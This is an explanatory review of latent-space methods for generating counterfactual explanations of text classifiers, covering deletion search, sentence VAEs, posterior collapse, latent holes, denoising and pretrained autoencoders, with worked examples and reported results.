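# Latent-space counterfactual explanations for text and the problem of realistic output

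## Counterfactual explanations of text classifiers and the idea of a latent space

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A counterfactual explanation of one of its decisions is a changed version of the text that the classifier labels differently. Comparing the two versions shows a change that was enough to reverse the decision. Latent-space methods are one way to produce such texts automatically. They turn the original text into a vector (a list of numbers), alter the numbers, and turn the result back into words. Researchers had some success with this approach on images and tables of data. A persistent problem with text is that the output may be ungrammatical or senseless, or may have little to do with the original.

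If a classifier labels the film review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age" positive and "Enormously tedious for moviegoers of any age" negative, the second sentence is a counterfactual explanation of the first label. It shows that replacing "entertaining" with "tedious" is enough to change the label.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its general definition, with automated decisions about people in mind. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. This states how the outcome depends on facts about the applicant without revealing the internal logic of the bank's program. It may be all the applicant needs in order to understand the refusal, contest it or do better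 next time. They borrowed the notion of the "closest possible world" from philosophy, so the ideal explanation describes the circumstances closest to the real ones in which the bank would have approved the loan. They added that several nearby alternatives may help a person more than the single nearest one.

### Searching for a nearby text

Finding a counterfactual is a search problem. Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. The task is to find an x′ close to x for which f(x′) differs from f(x). Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, put it as a constrained minimisation, where y′ is the label wanted and d is some measure of distance:

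minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Many methods fold the condition into the quantity they minimise:

d(x, x′) + λ · ℓ(f(x′), y′)

Here ℓ measures how far the classifier's output is from the target label, and λ is the weight given to this distance. A larger λ favours changes that flip the label over changes that stay near the original.

This is routine for a loan application. Income, debt and loan size are numbers, so a computer can use the gradient to find which way to change each one to lower the sum fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, recalculates and repeats. An income of £30,000 becomes £30,100, then £30,200, and so on until the decision changes.

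Words cannot be changed in small steps, because no word lies one per cent of the way from "entertaining" to "tedious". A computer may store these words as entries 5,204 and 17,960 of its vocabulary, but entry 5,205 is just the next word on the list and need not be closer in meaning to "tedious". Neural classifiers do convert each word into a vector before processing it, and a gradient can be computed for those vectors, but a small step from the vector for "entertaining" leads to a point that matches no word. Trying every possible text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words gives about 2 × 10^31 sequences of seven words, nearly all of them gibberish.

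The distance d is also a problem, because it is not obvious how to measure how far apart two texts are, as Robeer, Bex and Feelders (2021) point out in *Generating Realistic Natural Language Counterfactuals*. Adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve the meaning.

### Deleting words

The simplest way around the missing gradient is to allow only deletions. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) introduced a method that does this, called Search for Explanations for Document Classification (SEDC). It defines an explanation as a set of words from the document such that removing all of them changes the document's predicted class, but removing only some of them does not.

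SEDC first removes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's score moves towards another class. It then tries removing each remaining word along with the most effective one, and continues from whichever set of words has moved the score furthest. Once removing a set flips the label, SEDC ignores every larger set that contains it. This saves time, because checking all combinations would take a number of classifier runs that grows exponentially with the size of the set. Martens and Provost proved that for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, no explanation is smaller than the first one SEDC finds, but this is not guaranteed for other classifiers.

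Their main test used 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, for a firm that keeps advertisements off objectionable sites. In one explanation, the classifier no longer labeled a page as adult once the words "welcome fiction erotic enter bdsm adult" were removed. "Welcome" makes sense in this list because adult sites often open with a page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

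Deletion worked in this setting for two reasons. First, the classifiers treated a document as a bag of words, recording which words occur and how often but not their order, so a document with a few words removed was still an ordinary input. Second, Martens and Provost set out to explain only why a page belonged to the class of interest. A page with no evidence of adult content falls into the other class by default, so removing evidence is enough to change the classification.

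Neither holds for the sentiment of a sentence. Removing the praise from a positive review is not enough to make it negative. *Double Trouble*, a 2021 paper on explaining text classifiers, gives a small demonstration with the review about moviegoers, removing each of its seven words in turn, including "entertaining". The classifier still rated all seven shortened versions positive, with a confidence score of 1.0.

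When deleting words does flip the label, the remaining text may be incoherent. Robeer and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I loved how the police helped me solve my case", which has positive sentiment. Deleting words yields negative results such as "the police me solve my case" and "I how the solve case". They also give edits that a person might have written, such as "I hated how the police helped me solve my case" and "I loved how the police helped me solve nothing". All of these count as counterfactuals if a changed label is the only test. But the incoherent ones make poor explanations because they are off-distribution, meaning unlike the texts the classifier was trained on, and its label for them may have little bearing on how it treats real sentences. Robeer and colleagues call a text realistic if nobody could tell it from the other texts expected in its domain. Realism depends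 on the domain, since a realistic tweet would often make an odd film review.

### From words to vectors and back

Text cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so latent-space methods try to make small changes to a vector that represents the text. They need an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, and a decoder, a second network that turns a vector into a text. In an autoencoder, the two are trained together so that the decoder reproduces the encoder's input. The vector is usually much smaller than the input, so the encoder has to keep the information needed to reconstruct the text and drop the rest. The latent space is the space of all such vectors.

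Distance and direction are well defined there. One can move a hundredth of the way from the vector of a positive review to that of a negative one, whatever the decoder may make of the point in between. The hope is that a decoder trained only on real sentences will also produce real sentences from nearby vectors, so that the search never visits "I how the solve case". The methods in this family differ in their details but share four steps:

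1. Encode the original text x as a vector z = E(x).
2. Perturb the vector, giving z′ = z + δ. The change δ may come from a gradient, from random sampling or from another trained network.
3. Decode the new vector into a text x′ = D(z′).
4. Classify x′ again, and keep it only if f(x′) is the label wanted.

The last step is needed because a perturbed vector may lie well inside the region of negative reviews and still decode into a sentence that the classifier labels positive. The decoder also makes mistakes when there is no perturbation. The difference between x and D(E(x)) is the reconstruction error, which carries over to any counterfactual. A vector may also fall in a latent hole, a region that training did not cover and from which the decoder produces poor text.

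### Why the approach looked promising

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested nearly the simplest form of these steps in *Latent-CF*. Their method encodes an input as z, adjusts z by gradient descent until the classifier's probability for the decoded result, f(D(z)), reaches a chosen target, and then returns D(z). The target is normally 50 per cent, the boundary between two classes. They tried the method on handwritten digits, turning fours into nines and nines into fours, and on loan records with six features.

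On the digits, gradient descent on the pixels changed 96.9 per cent of the pixels, mostly by tiny amounts scattered over the image. Latent-CF changed 29.7 per cent, mostly around the strokes of the digit. It took 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.3 for the direct method and 7.3 for a more elaborate competitor. The loan records give an example of realism in tabular data. For one applicant with a 94.6 per cent predicted chance of default, descent on the features produced a counterfactual that raised annual income from $51,000 to $79,500. Latent-CF raised income only to $52,300 and relied mainly on a smaller loan, less debt relative to income and a better credit score.

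The margin in realism was narrower than these cases suggest. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated how common each pixel value was in the target class and averaged over the image. Latent-CF scored 0.1326, and the best method working directly on pixels scored 0.1314. Because the measure treats each feature separately, it can miss combinations of ordinary values that never occur together. This is the usual failure in text, where a string such as "I how the solve case" contains only common words but doesn't form a sentence. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each input as a probability distribution kept close to a fixed one, so that new vectors can be drawn and decoded. It did not significantly improve results on their measures.

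Work on images and tables also supports using a latent space to make counterfactuals realistic. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) describes REVISE, a latent-space method, as the state of the art in producing plausible counterfactuals.

Searching in latent space does not guarantee a small change to the input, because nothing in a decoder's training forces equal steps in latent space to produce equal steps in the output. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, state that such a search guarantees neither few changes nor short distances in the original input. They compared two latent methods with two that perturb the input directly, using each to find inputs that would raise a predicted number by a fixed amount. On house sales, the latent methods produced records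 that looked more like the training data but lay further from the original house, at average distances of 3.5 and 2.0, against 1.4 and 1.0 for the direct methods. On used cars, the latent methods produced records several times closer to the original than the direct methods did. The effect on distance therefore depends on the data, and a method that has to stay close to the original input must check the distance in the output. *LeapFactual* (2025) describes a related problem for images with many classes, where the path through latent space may cross the regions of other classes and end far from the starting image.

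Latent-CF is harder to apply to text than to images. Its gradient runs from the classifier back through the decoder to z, and with pixels every step is continuous. A text decoder ends by choosing discrete words, and the gradient cannot pass through that choice. Encoding a sentence therefore only moves the discreteness of language to the end of the process. A text system has to guide its search with something other than the finished sentence, such as a second classifier that works on vectors, and then check whether the decoded sentence changed as intended.

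### Judging a counterfactual text

Counterfactuals are judged on several qualities, and one can do well on some and badly on others. The simplest is validity, which is whether the decoded text gets the target label when it is run through the classifier again. For a set of texts, validity is the share that get the target label. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the original, in words or in meaning. To measure closeness in words, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) divides the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one. If edits and length are counted in words, changing "entertaining" to "tedious" in a seven-word text scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. To measure closeness in meaning, researchers usually encode both texts with a separate sentence encoder and compare the vectors.

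Validity and minimality tend to conflict. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models produced counterfactuals to their own predictions about people's income. When the models could make changes of any size, 97 per cent of the counterfactuals were valid on average. When the prompt specified the smallest change that would work, validity fell to 36 per cent. The inputs were records of personal data rather than reviews, but the same conflict exists wherever the nearest valid input is right at the decision boundary, because a slightly smaller change would leave the prediction the same.

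Proximity matters because unnecessary changes can mislead readers about what caused a prediction. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, the philosopher of science Freiesleben (2020) describes a rejected loan applicant who receives a counterfactual that changes their gender as well as the feature that mattered. Gender then looks like a cause of the rejection even if the model ignores it. Similarly, if a counterfactual review replaced "entertaining" with "tedious" but also replaced "moviegoers" with "children", a reader could wrongly conclude that "moviegoers" had affected the classification.

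Fluency is whether a text reads as grammatical, natural language. Plausibility is whether it makes sense and could occur in its domain. "Enormously edible for moviegoers of any age" is fluent, but hardly anyone would write it about a film. Wang and colleagues treat the two as much the same thing, and automatic evaluations usually score them together with a single number, perplexity. This measures how unexpected a language model finds a text. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each a probability p based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

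perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

If the language model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. If one token in a four-token text instead has a probability of one in ten thousand, the perplexity rises to about 56. Researchers usually treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text, but the score depends on the language model used to compute it, and a text with a low score may still not make sense.

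An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the classifier decides, but the literature uses the word loosely. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* uses it for whether the counterfactual changes the model's prediction, which is validity. Robeer and colleagues report "fidelity", but for classification they measured how well the labels of the generated texts matched the targets, which is also a form of validity. A text can get the target label and still mislead, as the example of the loan applicant's changed gender shows.

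Plausibility can even conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a sentiment classifier has wrongly learned to score reviews lower when they mention a particular actor. The faithful counterfactual changes only the name. A generator trained to write convincing negative reviews is more likely to change the adjectives, and its fluent output would hide the classifier's fault. *Faithful Model Explanations* treats the two as separate objectives that should coincide only when a model has learned plausible patterns.

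### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Searching for a close input with a different label is also a way to attack a classifier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the best-known cases, the change is too slight for a person to notice. Attackers can find such inputs by minimising the same sum of distance and label error, and in Freiesleben's account of the debate, some writers conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing.

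His argument against this begins with a perfect classifier, one that is right about every input that has a right answer. It still has counterfactuals, because for an image of a 3 there is some similar-looking 9 that gets a different label. But it has no adversarial examples, because those must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be labelled rightly or wrongly. He also draws a smaller distinction, that a counterfactual should be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example still works if it is a little further away.

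*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, contrasts the imperceptible change that an attacker typically wants with the few, distinct changes that suit an explanation. Faint changes spread over thousands of pixels may flip a label, but a reader can't learn anything from them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as the standard failure of gradient methods on images. They respond by attacking the image's representation in a generative model instead of its pixels.

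A changed word is always visible, unlike some changed pixels. Attackers on text therefore use synonyms or rephrasing, so that a reader would give both versions the same label. A counterfactual, by contrast, has to let the reader see what changed. Researchers disagree about whether the reader's own label must change too. Wang and colleagues hold that a counterfactual should ideally change the human judgement along with the model's. Robeer and colleagues ask only that the difference be perceptible, and note that turning "him" into "her" in a sentiment task may be as noticeable as turning "good" into "bad". Their position suits explanation better, because developers need to know when swapping a pronoun flips the classifier's label even though no sensible reader would change theirs.

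## Sentence autoencoders: why some latent points decode to bad text

In a latent-space method, the decoder generates a sentence from a vector that the encoder never produced, so the result may not make sense. How often the decoder fails depends on how the autoencoder was trained, and much of the research on this question concerns variational autoencoders.

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) presents a sentence VAE that many later models extend. Its encoder and decoder are LSTMs, neural networks that process text one word at a time. For each sentence, the encoder outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over latent vectors, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in every dimension. The model draws a vector z at random from this distribution. The decoder then writes a sentence, choosing each word based on z and the words before it.

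### The VAE objective

Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible for each sentence x:

E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for the sentence, and E is the average over vectors z drawn from it. p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder produces the original sentence from z. The prior, p(z), is a fixed distribution, normally a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

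The first term rewards reconstruction. If it were the only term, the encoder would shrink σ almost to zero, because a decoder can reproduce a sentence more easily from a precise vector than from a noisy one. Each training sentence would become an isolated point, as in an ordinary autoencoder, and the space between the points would have no text assigned to it.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. Each dimension contributes

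½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

This term is zero for a dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 for one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. It therefore pulls the means towards the origin and keeps the distributions wide, so each sentence occupies a region instead of a point, and the regions fill more of the space.

The reconstruction and KL terms conflict because the decoder can distinguish sentences only if their latent distributions differ, but the KL term is smallest when all sentences have the same distribution.

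### Interpolation between two sentences

One way to examine the space between encoded sentences is interpolation. It takes points on the straight line between two vectors,

z(t) = (1 − t) · z₁ + t · z₂, for t from 0 to 1,

and decodes each of them. Bowman and colleagues tried this first with an ordinary autoencoder. The path began at "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and ended at "horses are my favorite animal". Along the way the decoder wrote "i were to buy any groceries", then "horses are to buy any animal", and later "horses the favorite favorite animal".

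Their VAE did better. One path led from "he was silent for a long moment" through "it was quiet for a moment" and "it was dark and cold" to "it was my turn", and every sentence on it was grammatical. The comparison is not quite even, because the VAE's paths joined random points in its latent space, while the autoencoder's path joined the encodings of two given sentences.

A counterfactual also has to resemble the original, and the VAE was weaker at this. When Bowman and colleagues encoded "we looked out at the setting sun" and decoded the mean of its distribution without any perturbation, they got "they were laughing at the same time". The model reproduced "i went to the kitchen" exactly, but was less accurate on longer sentences. They also found that sentences with similar syntax and opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", can have similar vectors.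 A search for the opposite sentiment might therefore succeed after a very short move in latent space but change the topic entirely.

### Posterior collapse

In most early training runs, the KL term fell to zero, which means that the encoder gave every sentence the same distribution and z carried no information. This failure, called posterior collapse, rules out latent-space counterfactuals because changing z has no effect on the text.

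Collapse happens because a word-by-word decoder can do well without z. During training it receives the true preceding words, which alone allow good predictions of the next one. Early on, z is mostly noise to the decoder, and any information in it increases the KL term, so the decoder learns to ignore z. The encoder then receives almost no training signal, and the model stays collapsed. Early VAEs for images avoided the problem because their decoders generated each pixel independently, which left z as the only source of information about the whole picture.

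Bowman and colleagues used two remedies. The first, KL annealing, multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises gradually from zero to one. The encoder can first store information in z without penalty, then must compress it as the weight grows. The second, word dropout, weakens the decoder by replacing a random share of the preceding words with an unknown-word placeholder during training, so the decoder has to get the missing information from z.

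These remedies worked only partly. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, an LSTM language model without a latent vector had an average negative log-probability of 100 per test sentence (lower is better). The VAE scored 101, of which the KL term made up 2, so its latent vector was in use but carried little information. When Bowman and colleagues hid all the preceding words from both models, the VAE scored 125 and the language model 135, and the KL term rose to 15.

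More word dropout also damaged the writing. On a corpus of 80 million sentences from e-books, a VAE trained without it decoded a random vector into stock dialogue ending in "he said". When the decoder kept 75 per cent of the preceding words, the output was more specific, such as "she put her hand on his shoulder and followed him to the door". When it kept none, the output was "i i hear some of of of". A counterfactual search can change more of the text when the decoder depends more on the latent vector, but the decoder also needs its own earlier words to write grammatically.

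Another remedy is to keep β, the weight on the KL term, permanently below one. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) found in *Educating Text Autoencoders* that a VAE with β = 1 collapsed completely on restaurant reviews and reconstructed almost nothing of its input. They used β = 0.15 for their comparisons. A lower β preserves more of the sentence but also weakens the pressure on encodings to fill the latent space.

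Posterior collapse remains a known problem, and *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) still lists KL annealing among the remedies that text VAEs need. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that collapse is more than a failure of optimisation. In their analysis, it sets in abruptly when the variance of the decoder's output exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, roughly the variance of the data in the direction where they vary most. This criterion is for VAEs in general and does not apply directly to a decoder that chooses words, but it suggests that the data and the settings can make collapse the natural outcome of training.

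### Points that training did not cover

A model that avoids collapse can still decode a moved vector into bad text. During training, the decoder receives only vectors drawn from the encoder's distributions for training sentences. The average of these distributions is called the aggregated posterior. The KL term pushes the aggregated posterior towards the prior, but it may still have regions of very low density. In those regions the decoder is extrapolating, and training doesn't ensure that its output is good.

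Such regions are easy to reach in a high-dimensional space. Suppose the latent space has 500 dimensions and the encoded sentences together follow a standard Gaussian. The squared length of a random vector is the sum of 500 squared coordinates, each 1 on average, so a typical length is √500, or about 22.4. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7.

Averaging two independent vectors halves the variance of each coordinate, so their midpoint has a typical length of √250, or about 15.8. This is nine standard deviations below the typical length of a sampled vector, and the chance of drawing a vector that short is less than 1 in 10^20. The decoder has therefore had practically no training on such vectors.

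A Gaussian is densest at the origin, but almost no draws land within 15.8 of it because that region has such a tiny share of the volume. The midpoint is nearer to the origin than either end, so it can have a very high density under the prior and still be unlike anything in training.

The size of the effect depends on how far the vector moves and on the number of dimensions. Moving only a tenth of the way from one vector to the other reduces the typical length to 20.2, about three standard deviations below normal. In 32 dimensions, a common size for sentence VAEs, the midpoint has a typical length of 4.0, compared with 5.7 for a random vector, and just under 1 per cent of random vectors are that short. A midpoint rescaled to the usual length may still be far from any encoded sentence.

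A trained encoder's vectors may also be distributed quite differently from the prior. Some dimensions may carry no information, so that a strange value there does no harm. In others, the values may be far larger than a standard Gaussian would give. Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026), in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, measured this in autoencoders they built from two small language models. Before they added any pressure towards a Gaussian, the coordinates had a standard deviation of 278 and a maximum of 7,296 in the model based on Gemma, and a standard deviation of 2.2 in the one based on Qwen2.5. The calculation for 500 dimensions therefore only illustrates how a straight line can leave the data, and anyone using a particular encoder has to measure where its vectors lie.

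### Neighbours with unrelated meanings

Even when encoded vectors cover the latent space, some points can still decode to bad text if neighbouring vectors stand for unrelated sentences. The reconstruction loss doesn't prevent this, because it only trains each vector to decode to its own text. Shen and colleagues studied the consequences in an adversarial autoencoder, which has no KL term. Instead, a second network learns to distinguish encoded vectors from samples of the prior, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

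Training a sentence autoencoder only to reconstruct its input provably does not favor an orderly latent space. Suppose each of n training sentences is assigned its own latent point. If the encoder and decoder are powerful enough, the lowest reachable reconstruction loss is the same for every assignment, including a random one. This holds even if the decoder's output probabilities can change only gradually with the latent vector, because the loss contains no information about which sentences are alike.

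In a small experiment, Shen and colleagues generated 500 sequences of zeros and ones in five clusters, where sequences in the same cluster shared most of their digits. The autoencoder reconstructed every sequence perfectly and matched the prior, but it mixed the clusters together in its latent space. With restaurant reviews, one of the five nearest neighbours in the latent space to "my waitress katie was fantastic, attentive and personable" was "the crab po boy was also bland and forgettable".

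The theorem describes the best possible solution, but real training may arrive at something more orderly. Most of the other neighbours of the waitress sentence were also about service. A VAE also has some protection, because the random noise added in training makes it decode a whole region around each mean to the same sentence. But the noise doesn't depend on how similar texts are, so it doesn't determine which sentence occupies the next region.

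### Errors in word-by-word decoding

The decoder can add its own errors when it starts from a poor latent vector. In training, it predicts each word from the true preceding words, but when generating text, it predicts from the words it has already written. Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling* that one early mistake affects every later prediction and that the model cannot correct it without starting again. For example, a vector halfway between a positive and a negative review might make "never" slightly more likely than "really" as the second word. Once the decoder has written "I never", it has to continue with words that fit that opening, even if the rest of the vector encodes praise.

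The decoder may also drift towards common phrases. When z gives little usable information, the next word depends mainly on the preceding words, and the most likely continuation is usually generic. When Bowman and colleagues had their models fill in missing sentence endings, the language model without a latent vector favoured endings such as "he said". A separate language model assigned its sentences very slightly higher probability than the VAE's, although a classifier could distinguish them from real text more easily. A decoder can therefore produce text with low perplexity after losing the content of the original, and a counterfactual produced this way would read well without explaining anything.

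### Evidence for latent holes

Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, tested whether moved vectors leave the region that training covered. They trained a VAE with 80 latent dimensions on Yelp restaurant reviews, without sentiment labels. One dimension predicted sentiment with about 75 per cent accuracy, while the others did no better than chance. They then changed this dimension's value and decoded the result, which is very close to what a latent counterfactual method does.

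Their example begins with "the pizza is offered without toppings and it's lacking in flavor". A move of one standard deviation left the review negative, with the flavour now "lacking in pittsburgh sauce". Two standard deviations gave a mixed review, in which the pizza was "more than fresh" but the food still lacked flavour. At the most extreme value found in training, the review became positive but no longer mentioned pizza. It praised the service as "a great cut" and called the food "top notch in charlotte".

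Xu and colleagues then estimated the density of the aggregated posterior at the vectors of 1,000 test sentences before and after such moves. Larger moves lowered the density more. They also used a method from topology to test whether the densely populated parts of the space were connected. These parts formed one piece for a VAE trained on images, but for text they formed many separate pieces at every scale examined. Xu and colleagues' explanation, which they called the latent vacancy hypothesis, is that a moved vector often lands in a vacant region, where the decoder cannot generalise.

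The density measurements alone do not prove that vacant regions cause the bad text, since a large move might lose the pizza topic for other reasons. Xu and colleagues so also built a VAE in which moves stay inside a well-covered region. Part of its vector must be a weighted average of a few learned, mutually perpendicular vectors, and a user changes a sentence by changing the weights. Additional training terms spread the sentences throughout this region. In this VAE, the density hardly fell after a move, and the populated region was a single connected piece. The pizza review became "the pizza is full of spicy and it's delicious". The move changed the sentiment and kept the topic, which supports the hypothesis, although "full of spicy" is not good English.

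Li, Peng and Lin (2021), in *On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation*, looked for holes from the decoder's side. They moved along a line in very small steps and compared neighbouring points z₁ and z₂ by the ratio

distance between the decoder's outputs / distance between z₁ and z₂

They counted a point as part of a hole when this ratio was an extreme outlier, which meant that a tiny step had caused a large jump in the output. To make the search manageable, they reduced the 32 latent dimensions to as few as three, and to eight for their main results. They searched inside a small box around several encoded training sentences and continued outwards from each hole they found. They repeated this for five VAEs on four datasets and collected 10,000 holes for each combination.

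Holes were widespread. In one run, the search found 200 of them in a box with sides of about 0.1, in a latent space more than 5 wide. The box surrounded real encoded sentences, so even a method that makes only small changes can land in a hole.

Decoding from a hole made the text only modestly worse. Li, Peng and Lin used a GPT language model to score sentences decoded from holes, from ordinary points right beside them, and from the same positions in an untrained VAE. For a basic VAE on Yelp reviews, the average perplexity was 428 for holes, 386 for their neighbours and 18,241 for the untrained VAE. Across all 20 combinations, perplexity was 1 to 15 per cent higher for holes than for their neighbours, and the difference was statistically significant in 18. Sentences from holes usually followed basic grammar but often made no sense, as in "the bridge was an old gentleman".

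Li, Peng and Lin concluded from the gap between trained and untrained models that holes are not vacant and that Xu and colleagues' hypothesis fails. But Xu and colleagues used "hole" to mean a region of low density, which their larger moves reached, while Li, Peng and Lin used it to mean a sudden jump in the output, and looked for jumps close to encoded sentences. Their result shows that points near the data retain some information even where the output jumps, but it does not show how a decoder behaves far from the data. They also found that models with denser holes wrote worse text overall, but this is a correlation across only five models per dataset, and differences in general quality could explain it.

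### Denoising the input

Shen and colleagues changed the training to place similar sentences close together in the latent space. Their denoising autoencoder receives a sentence with some words deleted at random and has to reconstruct the original. When two sentences share many words, the deletions can remove the words that distinguish them, leaving nearly identical inputs. If the encoder put these inputs far apart, the decoder would have to learn to produce the same text from several distant points. Shen and colleagues proved for simplified cases that the denoising loss favours placing similar sentences together.

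The denoising autoencoder was tested on Yelp reviews, with a 30 per cent chance of deleting each word. Of the ten sentences nearest to each sentence by number of word edits, it placed about one and a half to two times as many close by in latent space as the same autoencoder without denoising.

They also tested an edit that resembles a counterfactual. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive sentences and those of 100 negative sentences, and took the difference between the two averages as a "sentiment vector" v. They then added v to the vectors of other reviews, or subtracted it, to reverse the sentiment. The table shows the share of outputs that a classifier judged to have the target sentiment, the overlap with the original and the perplexity. Overlap is measured by BLEU, which compares short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100.

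| Autoencoder | Shift | Target sentiment (%) | Overlap with original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without denoising | v | 7.2 | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| Without denoising | 1.5v | 25.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Without denoising | 2v | 57.5 | 27.4 | 139.8 |
| With denoising | v | 36.2 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| With denoising | 1.5v | 73.6 | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| With denoising | 2v | 91.8 | 7.3 | 61.8 |

At the largest shift, denoising cut perplexity by more than half and raised validity from 57.5 to 91.8 per cent, but almost none of the original wording remained. It is fairer to compare the models at the same validity. Interpolating between the rows for v and 1.5v, we estimate that the denoising model would reach 57.5 per cent validity with an overlap of about 28 and a perplexity of about 48. That overlap is about the same as without denoising, while the perplexity is about a third as high. Denoising made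 the edited sentences much more fluent, but at a given validity it did not bring them closer to the originals.

The individual outputs show the same pattern. At the smallest shift, the denoising model changed "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" to "the food is tremendous and fresh", which would make a reasonable counterfactual. At the largest shift, it produced "the food is gigantic". The model without denoising left the sentence unchanged at the two smaller shifts and produced "the food is entirely and beef" at the largest.

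### Larger pretrained models

Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) addressed the problem through scale in *Optimus*. Optimus is a VAE whose encoder starts from BERT, a language model pretrained to represent text, and whose decoder starts from GPT-2, a language model pretrained to generate text. The latent vector enters GPT-2 in two ways: as an extra memory available to every layer, and as an addition to the representation of each word. Li, Gao and colleagues trained the combined model on about two million sentences from Wikipedia. A later method for explaining text classifiers uses Optimus as its generator.

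To prevent collapse, they repeated the annealing cycle ten times. In each cycle, the KL weight stayed at zero for the first half, rose to one over the next quarter and stayed there for the last quarter. They also set a minimum value λ for each dimension's KL term. Once a dimension's KL falls below λ, removing more information from it does not lower the loss, so each dimension can keep a small amount.

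With λ = 0.5, all 32 latent dimensions were active on Yelp reviews, meaning that their values varied with the input. An earlier LSTM VAE with ordinary annealing had one active dimension. Perplexity on held-out reviews fell from 40.4 to 22.8. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 101.4 to 26.7, and active dimensions rose from 0 to 32.

Most of the gain in perplexity came from the pretrained decoder. GPT-2 without any latent vector, adapted to the same data, scored 23.4 on Yelp and 24.2 on the Penn Treebank. These scores measure how well a model predicts real sentences, not how good the text decoded from moved vectors is. Li, Gao and colleagues illustrate the latter with examples, including an interpolation from "children are looking for the water to be clear" to "there are two people playing soccer". The midpoint is "the people are watching a group of ducks", which is fluent and plausible,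 but ducks appear in neither of the original sentences. The researchers acknowledged that Optimus was still undertrained and could control only sentences of moderate length.

Fluency is easier to measure along such a path than the preservation of content. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) tests preservation by taking 200 pairs of sentences that share a particular word in a particular role, such as the same predicate, and counting how many of the sentences between them keep it. A model trained with labels for these roles kept the shared content more often than the alternatives did, especially when it was a predicate. This test is closer to what a counterfactual needs than a perplexity score is, but it covers only content that both ends have in common.

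### Text autoencoders since 2025

Recent autoencoders have nearly eliminated reconstruction error. Many are used with diffusion models, which generate a latent vector by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Both diffusion models and counterfactual methods need a decoder that tolerates slightly wrong vectors.

Cosmos, an autoencoder by Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues, shows that a model can reconstruct texts accurately but still produce bad text from the points between them. A version trained only to reproduce its input could compress 512 tokens into 16 vectors and recover every token. But when they interpolated between 1,000 random pairs of texts, passed each point through the diffusion model and decoded it, perplexity rose steeply with distance from the original texts. They then trained the autoencoder to reconstruct both the words and the encoder's internal representations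 after blanking out or adding noise to those representations and deleting random features of the latent vectors. Perplexity still rose between texts, but much more slowly, and the decoder could reconstruct texts almost perfectly even when substantial random noise is added to their vectors.

They also found that a generated vector does not return to the same place when it is decoded and then re-encoded. The extra training reduced this discrepancy but did not remove it. A classifier applied to a counterfactual's moved vector may therefore be scoring a different point from the one that represents the finished text, even if that text is fluent.

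Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model*, trained the encoder, decoder and diffusion model together and added noise to every vector before decoding it. They argue that the usual word-level loss then forces the encoder to push all sentences well apart, so that the exact words can be recovered despite the noise. They instead trained the encoder to preserve the internal representations of a pretrained model, with squared error as the loss. Two similar sentences can then stay close, because decoding to something between them adds little to this loss. Their model produced better text than other diffusion language models, at 2 to 13 times the speed. They tested it on writing new text from noise, whereas an edit to an existing sentence must also keep most of the original.

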